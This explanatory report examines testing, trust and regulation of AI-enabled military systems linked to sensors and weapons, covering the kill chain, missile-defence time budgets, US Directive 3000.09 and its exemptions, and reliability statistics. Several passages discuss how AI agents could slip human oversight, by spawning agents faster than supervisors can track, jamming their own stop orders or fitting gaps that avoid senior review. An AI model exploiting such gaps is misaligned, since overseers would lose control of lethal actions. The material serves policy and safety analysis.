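# Trust and verification for AI-enabled systems with access to sensors and weapons at machine speed

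## The four kinds of access and what machine speed means

Armed forces use AI-enabled systems to search images, identify vehicles, guide weapons and plan operations. In an AI-enabled system, software that has learned from data, or that reasons with a trained model, performs part of the task. Some of these systems work at machine speed, which means they sense, decide and act before a person could review each decision. The officer in charge of such a system therefore has to rely on what testers established beforehand and on the limits engineers built in.

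How much testers need to establish depends on what the system can access. Software that only reads a camera feed can mislead the people who watch its output, but if the same software is connected to a gun, its mistakes can kill. A system can have four kinds of access: to sensors, to shooters (any weapon or launcher that the system can assign or fire), to the radio spectrum and to computing resources.

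### One engagement through the kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The National Academies' *Architecture and Data* (2022), part of a review of the US Air Force's programme to link its sensors, networks and weapons, lists six steps: find, fix, target, track, engage and assess. Many manuals put tracking before targeting, and in practice the two overlap.

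Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher stops beside a wood and prepares to fire. Finding it means that someone notices it in a satellite image or a drone's video. Fixing it means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Targeting it means deciding whether to attack it, and with what. A sensor then has to track the truck until the weapon arrives, because the truck may drive off. Engaging it means firing the weapon, and assessing the result means determining whether to fire again.

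In the process that the National Academies described, people joined these steps by hand: operators watched separate feeds, took notes on paper, telephoned one another and walked between computer hubs to compare information. Software can take over at each of these points. An image classifier can flag the truck, and another program can match it with a launcher in range. Between those two steps, data fusion merges reports from different sensors. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle at 45 mph while a camera tracker measures 38 mph. An AI agent (a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory) could work out that both sensors are tracking the same vehicle, with different delays and from different angles.

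The Air Force used AI in the kill chain during an exercise at Ramstein, Germany, in February 2021, where it helped to "dial in targets to fire upon". The National Academies' committee received no information on how well the programme's components performed overall and drew no conclusion about them. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2021) reports the US Army's statement that AI and autonomy cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in its Project Convergence 2020 test. The software identified and located the targets, and a person then approved the shot. The figure comes from one engagement in a test environment and measures elapsed time, not whether the target was the right one.

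Keeping a person at the "engage" step may preserve less control than it appears to. Davidovic argues that fusion and analysis often explain why a force hit one target and not another, so whoever approves the shot relies on a picture that software has already put together. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story about technologies already in use, begins at that early stage. Algorithms scan satellite images of a town for changes and flag twelve sites as potential targets in one month. At one site, the only evidence is unmarked trucks entering and leaving a disused community centre.

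### What each grant of access adds

The four kinds of access each divide into smaller permissions, which a commander can grant or withhold separately.

| Access | Permission | New harm | Question to answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Read them | A wrong label enters the picture that everyone shares | How often does the software err in the terrain and weather where the unit will fight? |
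| Sensors | Direct them | A gap opens where a sensor stopped looking | Which areas must never lose coverage, and who notices if they do? |
| Shooters | Propose a target | People approve a wrong target because the machine offered it | Do operators reject bad proposals in the time they really have? |
| Shooters | Assign a weapon | The choice endangers bystanders or leaves another threat uncovered | Does the software account for nearby civilians and remaining ammunition? |
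| Shooters | Fire | An error kills before anyone can intervene | Where, when and against which objects is the error rate tolerable? |
| Spectrum | Choose frequencies | Friendly radios and radars suffer interference | Does the system keep off protected frequencies when the band is crowded? |
| Spectrum | Transmit | The signal gives away the unit's position | Who can impose radio silence, and does the system obey? |
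| Spectrum | Jam | Friendly links fail along with the enemy's | Can a supervisor still stop the system while it jams? |
| Computing | Run processes | Other urgent tasks lose computing power | Which limits hold even if the model misbehaves? |
| Computing | Start further agents | Mistakes multiply and nobody knows how many agents are active | Can one command find and stop them all? |

The important distinction in sensor access is between reading sensors and directing them. People choose the evidence when a system only reads fixed sensors, but a system that directs sensors gathers the evidence its users will later use to judge its conclusions. Davidovic describes an agent that remembers how tree shade once altered the colour of an enemy vehicle. When it encounters a similar vehicle, it might send another sensor to confirm, or it might proceed at a lower level of confidence. Older software called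 for a human at thresholds that programmers had fixed. Davidovic argues that in an agent, the language model decides when to ask, and must interpret even a written rule about asking. This is true of rules given to the model as text. A separate program that blocks any command below a set confidence needs no interpretation, but it still depends on a confidence figure that the model may have supplied.

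Weapon designers can already divide such permissions by function. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and detonates by itself, but a person picks its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun picks out targets with motion detectors, while a person controls the trigger. Calling either weapon "autonomous" without saying which functions are automated tells a commander little about what needs testing.

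Access to the spectrum may have lethal effects, even if only indirectly. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, as Firlej and Taeihagh note, allowed such systems to carry out electronic attack on equipment as a form of non-lethal force. But if a supervisor's order to stop travels by radio, a system that jams the wrong frequency can cut off its own supervision. Ordinary transmissions can also interfere with orders by taking up network capacity. In a fictional scenario by two employees of the AI company Scale AI, published by the Modern War Institute, each robot dog guarding a command post sends 288 kilobytes an hour on routine patrol and 720 gigabytes an hour once it detects a possible human nearby. That is 2.5 million times as much, on a network that also carries orders and medical data. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a false alarm could crowd out the message that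 would correct it.

Computing access is the furthest from the weapon and the easiest to grant without much thought. An agent needs it to do anything. The US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, includes plans to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the department's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that directs groups of autonomous vehicles from plain-language orders. In June 2026, Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. Once one agent can start others, the amount of activity to supervise no longer depends on the number of human supervisors. Davidovic concludes that only another AI system could oversee such agents in real time, and that it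 would also have to interpret events.

### A time budget

Defence against anti-ship missiles is the standard example of machine speed. The Phalanx, which navies have used since 1980, is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that serves as a ship's last defence. It searches for, tracks and fires on incoming objects by itself, or recommends firing to an operator, depending on how the crew has set it. It follows conventionally programmed rules, not rules learned from data, but any system doing the same job would face the same time limits.

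Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, and the ship's radar first detects it at 25 km, roughly where a sea-skimming missile comes over the horizon. The ship's gun has a range of about 1.5 km.

- Time from detection to impact: 25,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 83 seconds.
- Time inside the gun's range: 1,500 ÷ 300 = 5 seconds.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. If each decision takes 10 seconds, twelve missiles arriving together require 120 seconds, but the operator has time for only eight decisions before they strike. Approval also has to come before a missile enters the gun's range, which leaves 78 seconds, enough for seven decisions. In general, if *R* is the detection range, *r* the weapon's range, *v* the missile's speed and *t* the time per decision, the operator can decide on (*R* − *r*) ÷ (*v* × *t*) targets, rounded down. Tripling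 the missile's speed reduces the number of targets from seven to two.

This arithmetic alone does not show that people must be taken out of the loop. Two operators splitting the twelve missiles would finish in 60 seconds, and an operator who could approve the raid as a single group would need only one decision. Detection from an aircraft would lengthen *R*. Removing the operator would not save the ship if the gun were its only defense. Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second and typically uses 100 or more on a target, so in five seconds it could engage at most three missiles, even if it took no time to swing from one to the next. The ship has to engage most of the raid much further out, which means deciding earlier, on weaker evidence.

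The alternative is a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can stop it but need not approve each shot. Phalanx passes a target to its precise tracking antenna at about 8 km and opens fire at about 2 km. If the target is moving at 300 metres per second, the supervisor has 20 seconds between those points to notice a mistake, and must cover all targets at once. Experiments are needed to find out whether a person can use that time well. A US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, and that people can also build judgment into automation beforehand. Phalanx has some judgment built in this way. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could still manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within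 limits that the crew can adjust. It does not use identification friend or foe, the radio interrogation that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves.

### Verification, validation and trust

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. An accident in October 1989 shows the difference. During a firing exercise off the US east coast, the Phalanx gun on USS *El Paso* hit a target drone, then fired again at the wreckage as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. The falling drone apparently still met the gun's criteria for a threat. Verifying the gun against those criteria would not have revealed the fault, because the fault was in the criteria themselves.

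Military testing has long reflected this division. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testing in the US Air Force checks technical specifications, and operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish the mission with the system in realistic conditions. Learned software makes both kinds of testing harder. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) explains that training data should be sound, meaning each example is a legitimate input, and complete, meaning the examples cover everything the system may encounter. Completeness is harder to achieve because nobody can collect data on events that have not happened yet. Simulation fills some gaps if someone has identified them. Retraining on new data produces a new version of the model, which must be evaluated again.

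Trustworthiness is a property of the system. The National Academies recommend a definition by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, with three conditions. When employed correctly, the system must dependably do well what it should do, and it must dependably avoid doing undesirable things. Its intended users must also dependably employ it correctly. The last condition matters most at machine speed, because a weapon that works perfectly when experts use it fails this condition if tired crews misuse it. Tate calls a system assured when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use "in specified contexts", so authorisation to fire at sea does not extend to firing near a city.

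Calibrated trust, by contrast, is the user's reliance on a system when it matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Suppose a detector identifies vehicles correctly 98% of the time in open desert and 70% of the time in forest. An operator who accepts every answer may be well calibrated in the desert but dangerously over-trusting in the forest. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Under-trust is also a problem. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, describes users who constantly monitor or override a system and so lose much of its benefit. Lee and See write in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance when complexity makes complete understanding impractical.

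Trust in a machine also differs in kind from trust in a colleague. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) identify a form of trust that rests only on judgments of predictability or reliability, and so can apply to any artifact. Convery gives the example of satellite navigation, which people trust because it works every day, even though they don't see its calculations. Convery thinks the same could happen with AI, as analysts compare its results with their own and gradually stop questioning them. But a long record of success carries over only to similar conditions. Satellite navigation performs much the same calculation each day, while a target recogniser may have to interpret scenes that an enemy has arranged to fool it.

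People trust colleagues for more than their reliability. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) uses research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to distinguish performance trust (in reliability and capability) from moral trust (in sincerity and ethics). A soldier who knows that a comrade cares about civilians can expect restraint in a situation that neither has rehearsed, which reliability alone would not assure. Wood describes a system that finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them without fail, but never takes account of civilians nearby. A system with safeguards might deserve more trust even if it struck less reliably.

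Wood does not think users need to see inside the system. People are opaque to one another, and a dog handler learns when to let go of the leash without understanding the dog's brain. Wood proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI the same way, as handlers who know their system from long practice and answer for what it does. The main attraction of this comparison is that it keeps responsibility with a person. One weakness is that a software update can alter a model's behaviour between missions, whereas a dog's temperament does not change overnight. The comparison also depends on the handler having time to intervene.

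### The case for speed and the case against it

Delay can kill. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, whose crew expected no attack and had left the ship's Phalanx gun on standby. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died. The gun could not stop the missiles while on standby, though it might not have stopped them even if it had been active. In January 2024 a Houthi missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before Phalanx shot it down. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers a mile in about five seconds. Convery extends the argument to attack, because a mobile launcher may stand still only briefly, and destroying it in that interval prevents it from reloading and firing again. A commander also cannot slow the fighting alone if the enemy's machines keep up the pace.

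An incident involving the same gun supports the opposing case. On 25 February 1991 the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when Iraq fired two missiles towards nearby ships. The battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. *Jarrett*'s gun locked onto the chaff and hit *Missouri* with four rounds, injuring no one. A British destroyer, HMS *Gloucester*, shot the missiles down.

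That error ended with one burst from one gun, but in a network that links many sensors to many shooters, a wrong label can reach every weapon that uses the shared picture. If the Army's figures are right, a chain that takes 20 seconds could complete sixty engagements in the 20 minutes that one used to need, and all sixty could rely on the same faulty data. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington worried that human checks may not keep up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, adds that commanders who struggle to keep up come under pressure to delegate more, so a system designed for human control may in practice run without it. But the National Academies found that the slower routine of paper notes and telephone calls was also prone to human error.

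Much of the disagreement fades once the deadline is stated as a number. When a missile is 25 km from a ship, its speed and distance determine the time available, and the commander cannot extend it. A commander may have minutes to decide about a launcher beside a wood, and usually has hours or days for a building that has stood in the same place for years. When staff spend 20 seconds on such a building, they are hurrying to meet their own output targets.

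## What the rules require before an AI-enabled weapon is fielded

A ship may have 83 seconds to defend itself against an incoming missile, but governments can regulate the years beforehand, when engineers build the defence and testers try it out. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is among the most detailed sets of public rules. The department first issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

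The directive may soon change again. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version in early December.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only the targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy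 office when the department revised the directive, calls it a myth that this requires a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often interpret it that way. The policy does require senior leaders to approve some autonomous weapons.

Suppose a company offers the Army a drone that circles over a district until its machine-learning software recognises a missile truck, then dives into the truck without human approval. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check whether the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within limits of time and area, accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and resists failure and tampering. Lawyers must already have completed a preliminary review. Much of the other evidence is plans,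 because there is no finished drone to test.

Engineers then verify and validate the hardware and software, with repeated cyber tests, and the drone must work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A team playing the enemy would have to hang nets over the truck, park a decoy in the next field, jam the drone's navigation, and then change tactics after seeing which of these worked, as a real launcher crew does. Testers also look for unexpected emergent behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. The AI must be "robust according to design requirements". If the designers never considered civilian fuel tankers, a drone could meet those requirements and still attack one. Operational tests might expose the fault, but only if they include a tanker.

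The drone must finish its attack within the period and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it has to break off or get further input from an operator. A drone out of radio contact can only break off, so testers need to see it do so, including when its navigation system misplaces the district's boundary.

The directive's glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Designers must minimise the failures that lead to such engagements, whether the cause is a coding error, a decoy or a confused operator. Minimising means reducing the risk to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but the directive gives no number for "acceptable". Under the directive, the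 under secretary for research and engineering must oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without such thresholds, the approving officials must decide for themselves what rate of unintended engagements is acceptable.

Before the drone is fielded, it goes through a further review, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The three officials no longer accept plans alone. They verify that testers have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, and that demonstrations have shown its controls, training and doctrine allow operators to exercise judgment. They also check that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the environment, the data and the way units use the drone. A full legal review must also be complete.

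Testing must continue after fielding. When engineers change the software, testers check that critical safety features still work. If the change creates a new operating state, such as a mode for searching at night, they have to establish how the drone behaves in it. If the change affects how the drone moves between states, they may have to repeat operational tests of the whole system. The drone needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved.

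That wording is hard to apply to learned software. Retraining on a few hundred pictures of netted trucks may barely change the drone's behaviour, or it may make the drone worse at recognising school buses. The directive does not say how to tell a substantial difference from a minor one. It also requires rapid reprogramming, which adds more changes to test.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the testing requirements. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials apply these rules. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes a 2019 congressional research report, which found that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the senior review. In January 2023 an official declined to comment on individual weapons. The armed forces may have had no weapon that needed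 review, or they may have kept the reviews secret. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits, although it lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24.

"Appropriate" judgment is also undefined. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That is a sensible reason not to set one level for every weapon, but each test team still has to work out what an operator must be able to notice, and how quickly, for a particular weapon to pass.

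### The exemption for fast defences

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The most important exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" (a saturation attack uses more missiles or drones than a defence can handle). Such a weapon must target equipment, not people, and must protect a staffed installation or a crewed platform. Its operator must be able to stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Phalanx gun on a crewed ship fits this description. A weapon defending a base can be located elsewhere and connected to it through a network. Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

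Weapons exempt from senior review still need the same verification, testing and legal review. The department's acquisition guidance must also require programmes to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, before development and again before fielding. But the working group that supports the senior review only advises on whether a weapon needs that review when a service or agency asks it to.

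Supporters of the exemption can point to long experience. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Few civilian objects fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile, so a gun like Phalanx is less likely to fire at the wrong target. Slow approval can also get people hurt if it leaves crews undefended. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is meant to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding such defences (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

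Critics can answer that officials review a weapon months or years before it fires, so the speed of an attack is no reason to skip the review. Speed is closer to a reason for more scrutiny, because if an operator has 20 seconds to notice that Phalanx has chosen the wrong object, most mistakes must be fixed before the ship sails. The exemption also assumes that the operator can intervene in time, which needs evidence that the senior officials will never examine. A rule that limits targets to equipment does not keep people safe either, because aircraft have crews.

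A bill before Congress would narrow the exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4697, would require senior review of these defences wherever the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The reviewers would certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a different safeguard, which would give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal excludes time-critical defences. This exclusion is necessary because a ship's gun may have only five seconds to stop a missile.

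Where a weapon is used is a better test than how fast it acts. Decades of experience with guns that fire at missiles over open water are a poor guide to a learned system that defends a base beside a city. That system has to distinguish a hostile quadcopter from a news crew's, and whatever it fires lands on streets. Shared standards might replace some of the individual reviews. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the annual defence bill, has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons used against small drones.

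### What the definitions leave out

The directive governs weapon systems. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore applies only partly, or not at all, to much of the software described in the kill chain.

| What the software does | Do the test duties apply? | Is senior review necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Points the camera of an unarmed drone | No | No |
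| Ranks targets for a headquarters, separately from any weapon | Only if the department counts it as part of a weapon system | No, if a person then selects the target |
| Ranks targets inside a weapon whose operator then selects one | Yes | No |
| Jams enemy radios without an operator choosing each one | Yes | No |
| Attacks a computer network | No | No |
| Chooses a target and has a launcher fire at it, with no person deciding | Yes | Yes, except in the exempt defences |

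Other Pentagon policies cover some of these gaps. Horowitz said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the directive leaves out cyber systems for this reason. But the directive does not limit how much computing power an agent may use or how many other agents it may start.

The row on headquarters software matters most for AI agents. Just Security discusses Scale AI's idea of "agentic warfare", in which agents plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders, and finds it unclear where such agents fit in the Pentagon's categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a layer of software above the individual drone that merges intelligence, assigns tasks and may eventually select weapons. If a person approves the agent's first choice after a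 glance, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and no senior official has to review the agent beforehand.

Handing the last step to the agent would not avoid review so easily. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 text drops the word "human", but its glossary still defines an operator as a person. An agent therefore cannot be the operator who selects a target. If the department treated an agent and the launcher it is joined to as one system, they would form an autonomous weapon system, but a contractor that sells them separately could argue that they are two systems.

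Another gap is the meaning of "specific target group". The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A Just Security article gives the hypothetical case of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. A tank driving at 30 km/h covers 10 km in 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search some 300 square kilometres for vehicles that look like the ones the commander approved. It is unclear whether they would still be attacking the commander's target or choosing their own. Testers cannot verify that the swarm keeps to its targets until someone settles that question.

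The directive also classifies a weapon partly by what its users intend. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves but reportedly leave the final decision to an operator. A weapon used that way is semi-autonomous as long as nobody intends to use it otherwise, and commanders may not switch it to autonomous use without approval. That restriction is an order, which a commander under pressure could break more easily than a technical limit. S. 4697 would instead exempt a semi-autonomous weapon only if it had no "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". This would close the gap, but read literally, the exemption might cover almost nothing. The bill counts a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets unaided, yet it also lists identifying potential targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do.

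### Other rules and proposals

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Defense Department, which can rewrite it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697 in June 2026 to impose similar duties on the department by law, but the bill has not been enacted. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets, so its testing rules might still not cover software that ranks targets but isn't part of a weapon system.

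S. 4697 would require more specific proof than the directive does. Testers would have to include realistic civilian activity and repeat cyber tests every quarter, and the department would keep records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions. An uncrewed weapon that lost its communications could attack only targets that a person had already selected, so the truck-hunting drone would have to stop hunting when its radio link failed. The bill is weaker on the point that matters most at machine speed. Testing "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation, so a programme could leave those checks out.

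The Senate Armed Services Committee took up another version in June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's draft of the defence bill would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would give the main checking role to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the two chambers' negotiated text, which had not yet become law.

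Meanwhile the administration was pressing for faster adoption. The January 2026 AI strategy, with its plans for agents in the kill chain, is a policy for the department. Suppliers feel the new approach through their contracts, because on 9 January, according to Liang, Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Such a clause settles who decides what a model is for, but it is no evidence that the model is good enough for the job. (Anthropic's refusal of similar terms led to a dispute with the Pentagon.)

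The June memorandum binds the national security agencies and gives more attention to proof. They must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods. "Robustness" in the memorandum includes holding up "outside intended operating conditions", which is more demanding than meeting design requirements. If the updated directive adopts this standard, testers will have to try the truck-hunting drone in places where nobody plans to send it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for AI and gives outside regulators no role. This means the people who judge the evidence will work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

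British policy also relies on internal control. The November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) sets the standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. JSP 936 is a policy for the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, not an act of Parliament. Wider British doctrine refers to "context-appropriate human involvement", so a project team has to show that its arrangements suit the weapon and the mission. Neither phrase sets a minimum decision time or a maximum error rate.

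NATO's principles on the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, are political commitments by the allies. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. If a NATO force connected a British radar to an American launcher, the principles would give both countries a shared vocabulary but no common test for the combined system.

Talks at the United Nations have produced even less agreement. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The UN's 2023 New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding agreement. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement calling for "meaningful human control", which Australia did not sign. When the talks resumed in March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US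 Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged governments to act quickly. Just Security attributes the lack of a treaty partly to disagreement over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in early December 2026. States remain bound by the general law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. That law sets no maximum error rate for a target-recognition system, and each government decides how much testing is enough.

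## What test counts and mathematical proofs can establish

Suppose a government requires an autonomous weapon to make fewer than one wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters. Testers could run the weapon through many encounters and count its mistakes, or mathematicians could try to prove that some mistakes cannot happen. Counting is practical for error rates of about this size, as long as the tests resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Proof is possible only if a solver can handle the weapon's neural network and someone can write the requirement as arithmetic.

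### What a clean record shows

An encounter here is one occasion on which the weapon detects an object and either attacks it or leaves it alone. Let *p* be the probability of a wrongful engagement in one encounter. If the encounters are independent and *p* never changes, the probability of getting through *n* of them without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the highest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible. By convention they reject any *p* that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so the limit lies where

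(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate down to one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters with no failures. A weapon with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing that test, but this does not mean that a weapon that passes is 95% certain to be safe.

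A single mistake raises the number of encounters required to about 47,000. A weapon that meets the standard can also fail the test. One that errs on average once in 20,000 encounters, half the rate the standard allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a mistake.

The formula assumes that trials are independent and that test conditions match those in use, and neither assumption holds in war. Suppose the 30,000 encounters come from 300 flights, each with the same light, terrain and decoys throughout. In the worst case the testers have only 300 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is one in 100. If only 300 of the encounters took place in snow, a record with no failures bounds the failure rate in snow at one in 100 at best, which matters because the next campaign may be in winter. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of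 AI Uncertainty*, warn that a system may pass in one scenario and fail in others.

The rate *p* does not stay constant either. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software, unlike hardware, does not wear out. It gives a right or wrong answer to each input, and the randomness comes from the environment that supplies the inputs. The failure rate therefore depends on both the software and its environment. If an enemy crew finds a decoy that works, they will use it again, and the rate measured on the test range will no longer apply. Retraining also changes the software, so the test count restarts from zero unless engineers can show that the old results still apply.

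### When the acceptable rate is very low

A system that examines 10,000 objects a day and wrongly engages one in 10,000 would make about one wrongful engagement a day. Keeping the average below one a year at that volume would require a rate under one in 3.65 million. Under the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 11 million encounters without a wrongful engagement.

Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center applied this reasoning to much lower failure rates. Designers of life-critical systems such as flight controls may aim for a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a confident estimate of the failure rate.

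Butler and Finelli estimated what it would take to reach the target if engineers fixed faults as they found them. They extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

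Redundancy does not solve the problem. Several teams can write separate versions of a program that vote on the output, but multiplying the versions' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently, and no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates. Two target recognisers trained on similar pictures have the same problem, because one good decoy may fool both.

Faster testing helps with systems that receive inputs slowly. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would be no faster than normal operation. Testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing the answer.

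Other specialists differ on how far this pessimism should go. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where it can be, a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. These positions are compatible, because testing cannot establish a failure probability of one in a billion, but a well-funded programme can test 30,000 encounters.

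### Rare targets and long chains

A low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an air-defence network follows 10,000 tracks (moving objects that its sensors have detected), of which 20 are hostile. Its classifier flags 99% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 19.8 | 0.2 | 20 |
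| Not hostile | 99.8 | 9,880.2 | 9,980 |
| All tracks | 119.6 | 9,880.4 | 10,000 |

Only 19.8 of the 119.6 alarms, or about 17%, are real. A supplier could truthfully advertise the classifier as 99% accurate even though five out of six of its alarms were triggered by something harmless.

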